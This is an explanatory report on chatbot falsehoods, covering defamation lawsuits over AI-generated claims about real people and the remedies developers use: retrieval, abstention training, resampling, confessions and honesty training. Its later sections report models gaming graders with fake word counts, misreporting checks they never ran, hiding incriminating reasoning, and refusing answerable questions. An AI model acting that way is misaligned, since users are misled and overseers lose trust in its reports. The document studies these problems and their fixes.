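In May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit he was writing about. Covington's *Georgia court dismisses defamation suit against AI developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that ChatGPT falsely described the document as a complaint against Mark Walters for fraud and embezzlement. Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, had nothing to do with the lawsuit. He sued OpenAI, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia state court ruled for the company without a trial.

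Her first reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as a statement of fact. Riehl had received "flat-out fictional responses" from ChatGPT before, had accepted terms that mentioned incorrect output, and had seen several disclaimers. ChatGPT had also responded that it could not provide the information he wanted. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025), Walters also failed to show that Riehl believed the answer.

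Cason also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters argued that the company had acted with actual malice because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. But he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, says Walters could not prove even negligence and was not entitled to damages.

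The law professor Eric Goldman welcomed the result. In his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he points out that the judge rejected the idea that a developer is automatically liable for everything its model makes up. The judge also seemed to imply that taking steps against hallucination always rules out actual malice, which would go too far, because a company could work hard to reduce errors in general and still ignore a specific complaint.

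The judgment comes from a trial court, so courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. It also depended on the reader having unusually good reasons to doubt the chatbot's answer. Many participants in Liao and Sundar's experiment believed false advice from a chatbot, and a reader who had never seen a chatbot invent an answer might well have believed the one about Walters.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in October 2025. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. The 22 statements he is suing over date from August to October 2025, long after Google renamed Bard as Gemini, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as being about Bard. Bard's 2023 statements, which falsely linked him to a white supremacist, serve only as evidence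 that Google knew about the problem.

According to the complaint, Google's AI products generated statements that several women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Some answers mentioned an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Google argues that Starbuck has not adequately alleged that other people received the statements, that Google acted with actual malice, or that he suffered damage. It does not argue that any of the statements are true.

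The judge has not decided whether Starbuck is right. At this stage she must accept his factual allegations, and under Delaware's rules a case can proceed if success is merely possible. She distinguished *Walters* partly because that judgment came only after both sides had gathered evidence. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement.

Starbuck's most unusual evidence is the chatbot's own statements. He alleges that it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and that it reported giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google argued that manipulative prompts had produced the supposed admission, and that Starbuck wants the court to disbelieve what the AI says about him but believe what it says about itself. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not rule out, before seeing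 any evidence, that the AI could review its own programming and had accurately reported what it found.

That may be a fair application of a very low legal standard, but the chatbot's answers are poor evidence. The model had no basis for either statement unless its training text, its prompt, or a page or tool it used included a record of Google's intentions or of who received false claims about Starbuck. The exact number of users doesn't make the claim more credible, since models also give exact dates for birthdays they have never learned. The model may also have agreed with a suspicion in the question.

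Lawyers could test the admission by asking the same product the same question many times, and by asking whether Google had engineered it against people with the opposite politics. If the chatbot answered yes to that too, neither answer would prove much. Google's internal records would be better evidence than any answer from the chatbot.

Starbuck's letters to Google are more promising as evidence of actual malice. He wrote on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and Google's legal department received both before the first of the 22 statements appeared on 14 August. The judge has not seen the letters. To prove actual malice, Starbuck will have to show that the people responsible for the AI products knew about the false claims, or recklessly disregarded whether they were false, and let them continue.

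Even then, fabrication is harder to judge than a repeated newspaper story, because the alleged statements kept changing. Google would not have learned from a letter about an invented assault that its AI would later invent a shooting, but it would have learned that the AI was unreliable about Starbuck's conduct. The July ruling leaves open whether it is reckless to keep answering questions about someone after such a warning, which is probably the most important question in the case.

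### Keene v. Google

James Keene went to prison in the 1990s for conspiring to distribute drugs, and while there he helped the FBI gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), he alleges that in May and June 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said he was serving a life sentence without parole. One said he had murdered three women. The overviews cited a Wikipedia page that contained none of these claims.

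The model may have been given a page about both men and attributed facts about Hall to Keene. If so, the retrieved page was correct and the model introduced the error.

On 14 September 2026 Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, let Keene proceed with his claims about three of the four overviews. The fourth said that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking", which is much closer to the truth. Google argued that AI Overviews carry a disclaimer and that users could check the linked page. Keene disputes that the disclaimer always appears, so the judge set the disclaimer aside for now.

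Durkin reasoned that linked citations make a summary look more reliable, and that "many ordinary users would not conduct that further research". The experiments on verification support him. He also distinguished *Walters*, because someone who types a name into a search engine is looking for facts and has not asked an AI to write anything.

Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that he complained to Google three times in 2025 and received a private apology for an "unknown error". He alleges that the false statements continued, with an overview again stating in June 2026 that he had received a life sentence and another in September calling him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Keene must prove actual malice, and he argues that seventeen months without an effective correction show it. If he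 can prove that the same false claim reappeared after Google had acknowledged the error, he will avoid part of Starbuck's difficulty, because Google would have known that this specific claim was false. He would still have to show that the people responsible could have prevented the repetition and chose not to, or were reckless about it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In the Canadian case, a chatbot misled a customer rather than damaging anyone's reputation. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it.

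The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that a business carelessly gave false information and a customer reasonably relied on it. This finding did not require anyone to have known that the information was false. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

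It is uncertain whether the case involved a language model, though people often cite it as an example of hallucination. Moffatt used the chatbot in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, and Air Canada did not explain to the tribunal how its system worked. The ruling would apply equally to an outdated answer that an employee had written years earlier. It makes a business responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, but does not settle whether the business could recover the money from the model's developer.

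### The European route

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected, regardless of what anyone knew or intended. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a complaint against OpenAI under these rules with the Austrian data protection authority. The complaint said that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it could not correct the error.

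Its second complaint, in Norway in March 2025, concerned a much worse falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years. The answer also included real details, including his home town and the number of his children. Neither complaint is a finding against OpenAI.

Holmen would have trouble suing for defamation in Delaware unless he could show that someone else had received the chatbot's answer. Data protection law has no such requirement, and even an error that hardly damages a reputation, such as a wrong birthday, can break it. A data protection authority can order a company to correct its data and can fine it.

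A false birthday is harder to correct in a language model than in a customer database, because the model may not contain a stored birthday that the company can change. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same researcher, so deleting one of them would have achieved little. noyb argues that a company that can't make its system comply shouldn't use it to produce information about people. Applied strictly, that would require a chatbot to decline many questions about individuals that it usually answers correctly.

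### Whether developers should be liable

The case for liability starts with the person the false statement is about. Walters, unlike Riehl, did not accept OpenAI's terms or see its warnings. If the developer isn't liable, people in his position usually bear the loss, because there is no human author to sue. The developer earns money from the product and can do more than anyone else to make such errors rarer.

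The main argument against liability is that developers can't review answers before users read them. If developers had to pay for every false statement regardless of fault, their safest policy would be to have chatbots refuse questions about living people. Users would then lose accurate information too, such as how a politician voted. Liability for negligence would be less drastic, but courts would have to decide how much care is enough. Goldman warns that comparing a company with industry standards raises questions about what those standards are, which can make even a weak lawsuit expensive to defend.

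Warnings are a weaker defence than developers suggest. Nahar and colleagues found that they can help people detect errors, and an answer does little harm to anyone's reputation if the reader already distrusts it. But the person the answer describes depends on strangers to heed the warning, and some people never check.

American internet companies have another possible defence in Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects them from liability for what other people post. Google relied on other arguments in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's case. The Section 230 defence would be stronger for a falsehood that a chatbot copied from somebody's web page than for one it made up, which nobody else wrote. A company's liability could therefore depend on where the false statement came from.

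A compromise would make developers liable only if they fail to act after being told about a false claim. They would not have to foresee every false claim, and people like Keene would have a remedy against errors that keep coming back. But the rule could lead companies to suppress true statements whenever a powerful person complains, because investigating each complaint costs more than blocking the answer. It would also have to cover more than the exact sentence in the complaint, since a chatbot blocked from saying that a man murdered three women may still say that he is serving a life sentence.

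## Remedies and what each has achieved

A court can make a company pay for its chatbot's false statement, but the company still has to find a way to prevent others. Developers have several methods, each of which works on only some kinds of falsehood. Web search probably reduces fabrication the most, although it can also lead a chatbot to repeat false claims it finds online.

### Web search and retrieval

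Retrieval comes close to solving the problem for short questions with an answer on the web. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that GPT-5-thinking reached 95.1 percent accuracy on SimpleQA with web search. GPT-5, apparently without search, got 49 percent right on the same test in an experiment by Kalai and colleagues.

Longer answers seem to benefit from browsing too. OpenAI measured hallucination rates from 0.8 to 37.7 percent for seven of its models on three tests of long answers with browsing off. With browsing on, it tested only five of those models and found no rate above 5.7 percent.

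Fan and colleagues built a harder test, with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, and the chatbot must cite a source for its factual claims. Software opens the sources, including PDFs, and checks whether each exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated, as does a programming answer that uses something that doesn't exist, such as an invented software package. The table gives the rates for two models with and without search.

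| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2, though both models now have successors. Search did not help GPT-5.2 on legal cases, but reasoning before answering lowered its rate there from 46.4 percent to between 25.7 and 33.5 percent, depending on how much reasoning it did.

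A true claim counts as hallucinated in these rates if the cited page doesn't support it, so they don't measure how often statements are false. The results for research papers illustrate the difference.

| Problem | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference is wrong or doesn't exist | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| The source doesn't support the claim | 73.8% | 51.6% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

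With search, the models rarely made up a reference, but they often cited a real paper for something it doesn't contain. One model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper says that the answers should not change over time. One cause is that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open directly from the links they found. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, so Opus's lower rate may partly reflect sources that were easier to read.

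Such errors take a long time to find. Two postgraduate students needed about ten hours to check some 120 claims, or roughly five minutes per claim. Few users will spend that long, and counting the links in an answer is a poor substitute for checking them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an early evaluation of Perplexity in which citations had "little correlation with factual precision". It also links fabricated references to three gaps in the material a model can draw on: rare subjects, recent publications and restricted content. Search can help with recent publications, but not with articles that the search tool isn't allowed to open.

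A model may also ignore the documents it receives. Suppose a company's chatbot is meant to answer only from the staff handbook, and an employee asks about a kind of leave that the handbook doesn't mention. The model may describe a typical policy it learned in training. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) calls this a grounding violation, whether or not the answer is right. To detect it, the paper uses questions whose answers are verifiably missing from the documents, so that any answer is a violation. Ordinary accuracy tests miss the problem when they ask about well-known facts, because the model can often answer correctly from its training.

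### Training a model to abstain

A model that finds nothing reliable should decline to answer, which doesn't require much knowledge. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can decline a question in that language, while a model that has learned a little Māori must estimate its confidence.

The easiest method is to put an instruction in the prompt. Developers can also train the model on example answers that express uncertainty about questions it tends to get wrong, or reward it for abstaining instead of making a mistake. Or they can leave the model unchanged and train a separate program, called a selector, to decide which of the model's answers the user sees.

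*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards with a selector in October, testing the open-weight model Qwen3-14B on short factual questions without web search. It graded answers by the threshold rule from Kalai and colleagues, with every score multiplied by 1 − t, where t is the threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 points, a wrong answer loses 0.85 and an abstention earns nothing.

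In the reward experiments, the model wrote several answers to each question, and training made an answer more likely if it scored above the average of the others. The researchers ran four versions of this method three times each, and none of the changes they compared brought a consistent gain. In the version that trained the model on each question at three thresholds, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by only 2 percentage points.

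The scoring may be part of the difficulty. At a threshold of 0.6, a right answer earns 0.4 and a wrong one loses 0.6. At 0.9, a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9. The gap is one point in both cases, so comparing sampled responses with each other gives the same result at either threshold if all of them are answers. The size of the penalty affects training only if at least one response is "I don't know", so it rarely affects the training of a model that rarely abstains.

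Rewards still appear to matter. In an earlier round of experiments, Terven and colleagues trained some models with the usual benchmark scoring and others with a penalty for errors. When they graded all the models with a penalty, those trained with it scored higher in all six comparisons. This is more direct support for the argument that grading encourages guessing than a comparison of finished products is. But in five of the six, even the better model scored slightly below zero, so it would have done better by never answering.

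The selector worked better. It is a modified copy of the model that estimates the probability that a proposed answer to a question is correct. The researchers trained it on 8,000 of the model's answers, marked right or wrong, and used another 500 questions to calibrate its estimates. The user sees an answer only if the estimate is above the threshold. For comparison, the researchers used a simpler filter, in which they asked the original model whether its answer was true and calibrated the result in the same way.

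On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the system answered 30.9 percent with the selector, compared with 20.2 percent with the filter. Of the answers it gave, 14.5 percent were wrong with the selector, compared with 23.0 percent with the filter. These figures combine the results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

### Coverage against error

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. The published rates are enough to calculate what happens to 100 TriviaQA questions under different settings.

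| System | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold (average of both) | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 |
| Filter, threshold 0.65 | 31.0 | 9.2 | 59.8 |
| Selector, threshold 0.65 | 34.4 | 6.6 | 59.0 |
| Selector, threshold 0.85 | 18.5 | 2.4 | 79.1 |

Raising the selector's threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 avoids 4.2 wrong answers but loses 15.9 right ones, almost four for each error avoided. That trade-off may be worthwhile for someone checking the dose of a drug, but not for someone settling an argument about a film. At 0.65, the selector gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the filter, because it is better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

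This advantage depends on the questions. On NQ-Open, a second set of questions, the selector answered only 9.5 percent, and 43 percent of those answers were wrong. It still scored higher than the filter, but lower than a system that always abstained. Terven and colleagues had calibrated it on TriviaQA and did not adjust it for the new questions. A developer would face the same problem whenever users started asking about new topics.

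The grading was also too strict, because the software marked an answer right only if it matched a listed wording. When a person reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT, 40 that the software had marked wrong turned out to be right. The sample was not random, so it doesn't give a corrected error rate. The corrections barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, March 2026) reported much larger gains, but used only 50 questions and three older OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o). Ten questions could be answered from the text supplied. The models were supposed to decline to answer the other 40, for instance because the text lacked the answer or two sources contradicted each other. Hintsanen told the models to decline when the evidence was insufficient, and added a program that blocked poorly supported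 answers. Together, these measures cut the rate of wrong answers from 30–50 percent to 0–4 percent.

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, however, each refused one of the ten questions they could have answered. One refusal in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1 percent to above 40 percent, so the test is too small to show how often the models wrongly refuse. It also favours caution, since a system that refused every question would have scored 80 percent. Nearly all the improvement came from the instruction. With the instruction alone, the two GPT-4o models gave no wrong answers and GPT-3.5-turbo gave three. Adding the program reduced those three to two, but the combined system needed about 22 model calls per question.

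Abstention also can't help when the model is confident about a falsehood, such as a popular myth, or when a user wants a false article.

### Asking the same question several times

Asking a model the same question several times, known as resampling, detects fabrication without any outside source, because invented details tend to change from one attempt to the next. Comparing the answers is difficult because a model can word the same answer in many ways, such as "the Very Large Telescope" and "the VLT in Chile."

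In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed semantic entropy as a solution. As Terven and colleagues explain, the method groups answers by meaning before it measures how much they disagree. A language model can do the grouping by checking whether each of two answers implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, then:

semantic entropy = −(sum over all groups of p × log₂ p)

Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten times which telescope took the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Six answers name the Very Large Telescope in various wordings, three name Hubble and one names Webb. The entropy is:

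0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.30

The table compares this with three other invented cases.

| Question | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris 10 times | 0 |
| Which telescope took the picture? | Very Large Telescope 6, Hubble 3, Webb 1 | 1.30 |
| When is a little-known researcher's birthday? | Ten different dates | 3.32 |
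| What happens if you eat watermelon seeds? | "They grow in your stomach" 10 times | 0 |

Withholding every answer with an entropy above 1 would block the invented birthday. It would also block the answer about the telescope, even though the most common reply was right. It would let through the myth about watermelon seeds, because a model that makes the same mistake every time has the same low entropy as one that is consistently right. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, not consistent ones.

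Hintsanen's blocking program gives each answer three scores between 0 and 1, which measure how well three sampled answers agree, how stable the answer is when the question is reworded, and how many of its words appear in the supplied text. The program subtracts the average of these scores from 1 and blocks the answer if the result is above 0.55.

When two supplied sources contradicted each other, the models often picked one and stuck to it. Their answers agreed with each other and used words from the text. Even the lowest scores Hintsanen reports for these cases (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26) combine to 0.54, just under the limit. Without the instruction to abstain, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o answered in seven of the ten cases when they should have reported the conflict. Hintsanen suggests checking the sources for contradictions independently of the model's answer.

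In a minimal version of resampling, Kalai and colleagues ask a model the same question twice and have it abstain if the answers differ. Other researchers have applied resampling to references, since a model that invented a paper may give different authors each time. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method, compares whole passages instead of short answers.

The selector that Terven and colleagues trained takes less computation than semantic entropy, because it adds one step after the answer instead of generating many new answers. It can also learn from marked examples that some confident answers are wrong, which agreement between answers alone can't show. But Terven and colleagues did not compare the two methods, so it is unclear which catches more errors.

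Resampling is also a poor defence against lies. The censored Qwen models usually gave false information about the Uyghurs, so a system that selected the most common answer would select a false one.

### Confessions and honesty training

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a remedy for models that misreport what they have done. After answering, the model writes a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts.

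In training, a separate program scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog compares this to an "anonymous tip line".

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, apparently to satisfy a grader, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it said it had not met the requirement.

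OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4 percent of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions. If it had broken them half the time, it would have left nearly 9 percent of the violations unconfessed. The figure doesn't show how much the training added, because GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it.

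In a more informative test of the method, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader, which the model learned to fool in its answers. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, apparently because telling the truth was the easiest way to earn the reward. By the end, the model admitted nearly every failure.

OpenAI acknowledges that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior", so someone still has to read them and act. Most confession failures came from confusion, for example when the model did not recognise its own mistake. Confessions are therefore likely to miss many fabrications, because a model can invent a detail such as a birthday with no sign that it has done so.

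In a November 2025 study, Anthropic compared several ways of making models honest, using models with different kinds of dishonest behaviour. Training a model to report its own deception raised its average honesty rate from 27 to 52 percent across five settings that differed from the training. In three of them, researchers had trained the model to lie about something else. The training examples have to include situations in which the model would otherwise lie, because teaching it to give honest answers it already gives, such as that elephants are larger than mice, changes nothing.

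A later experiment, *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, casts some doubt on whether such training teaches honesty in general. The researchers trained a model on conclusions, some true and some false, about whether a man or a woman had written a text, then tested it on unrelated matters, including Chinese censorship. Its answers changed in the same way whether the conclusions were true or false. An improvement on an honesty test is therefore weak evidence of general honesty unless researchers also check what happens after training on falsehoods.

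Researchers can also make a model more honest without retraining it. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) recorded a model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one calling for an honest answer and the other for a dishonest one. They then added the typical difference between the two to the model's activity as it wrote, most strongly in the middle layers.

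Steering raised the honesty score on the MASK benchmark from 20.8 to 38.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 18.9 to 32.9 percent for Mistral 7B. A simpler version that changes only one layer made two Qwen models less honest but raised Mistral's score further, to 40.7 percent. The method requires few resources, but only someone with access to a model's internal activity can use it. The researchers chose their settings using a quarter of the same benchmark, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. Even after steering, the models were clearly honest in well under half of the examples.

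The most recent results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports from a model, such as claiming to have run a check that it never ran. With both models at their highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave misleading reports four times as often as Astra. In another test, where the search tool was broken, Sol failed to mention the fault ten times as often as Astra.

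These are large improvements, and they concern the kind of false report that users find hardest to check. But OpenAI changed many parts of the training at once, so the results don't show which change was responsible or whether confessions contributed. The card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning, which makes any remaining lies harder to find. Lie detectors don't yet solve this problem, since Anthropic found in August 2026 that trained detectors sometimes did barely better than a model simply asked to judge.

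### Refusals, source filters and corrections

Refusals are the main defence against users who ask for disinformation. They can work. GPT-5.2, for example, argued for conspiracy theories far less often than other leading models. But a refusal protects the public only if the user can't get the text elsewhere. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it.

Users can also disguise a request. OpenAI reports that Astra resists such attempts much better than earlier models, but its tests with fixed sets of disguised requests cover biology, violence and cybersecurity. A developer can describe a request for a dangerous pathogen in advance, but a request for a false story about tomorrow's election is harder to recognise because it can look the same as an honest request for a news article.

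Chatbots used to avoid many new falsehoods by declining to answer questions about recent events. By August 2025, they had stopped declining in NewsGuard's audits. Declining worked on claims that nobody had checked yet, but only because the chatbots also withheld correct answers about the news.

Source filters are more selective. They block websites with a record of publishing falsehoods, or rank them lower in search results. This can keep out a known propaganda network with few drawbacks, but much of the problem would remain. In NewsGuard's audit of the Pravda network, most of the answers that repeated a falsehood didn't link to the network's false stories. Propagandists can also register new domains. The false story about Chinese cargo planes appeared on well-rated news sites, which a filter would have let through.

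To correct a chatbot's false answer, someone can publish a fact check for the chatbot to find, or the developer can block a particular statement or retrain the model. In Full Fact's trial, a published fact check corrected all the wrong answers about one fake picture, but only some of those about another.

OpenAI also tests new models on conversations in which users reported a factual error. According to the Astra system card, Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to repeat the reported error, and makes substantially fewer errors overall in these conversations. This is good evidence that known errors can become rarer from one model to the next. But the person who reported an error has to wait for the new model, and the same false statement may still appear after that. James Keene alleges that, a year after his first complaint, Google's summaries again included the claim that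 he had received a life sentence.

Blocking works faster, but a narrow block can miss variants of the accusation, and blocking a person's name also withholds true information about them. Starting a new conversation may help a user who notices an incorrect reference, because Fan and colleagues found that between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in a chatbot's first answer appeared again in later answers in the same conversation.

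Filters and corrections fail on new claims because someone must first identify the bad website or the false statement, and by then many people may have read it. Retrieval has a similar delay, since the chatbot can't find a correction that nobody has written yet. Abstention and resampling don't need anyone to have checked the claim, but they depend on the model being uncertain, and it may be confident about a false story that several websites repeat.

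### Which remedy works on which falsehood

The table lists each remedy's effect on the four kinds of falsehood. Where no test has measured an effect, the entry is an inference from how the remedy works.

| Remedy | Fabrication | Repeated falsehood | Disinformation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Large reduction, but sources often don't support the claims | Helps if a correction is online, harms if only false pages are | Gives planted pages a way in | Little effect, since the model can misreport what it found |
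| Abstention | Fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones | Helps only if the model is unsure | No effect on a user who wants a falsehood | No effect, and "I don't know" can itself be a lie |
| Resampling | Catches details that change between attempts | Misses myths that the model repeats every time | No effect | Misses consistent lies |
| Confessions and honesty training | Helps only if the model can recognise the error | Little effect if the model treats the claim as true | Little effect on text that a user has requested | Clear gains in tests, but many lies remain |
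| Refusals | Prevent errors on blocked subjects, along with correct answers | The same | Stop some requests, but users can switch to another model | No effect |
| Source filters | No effect | Block known unreliable sites, but not errors on trusted ones | Block known propaganda sites until new ones appear | No effect |
| Corrections after a complaint | Remove or reduce known errors, but variants can return | Often work once the chatbot finds a fact check | Help after someone has exposed the false claim | Help only if someone discovers the lie |
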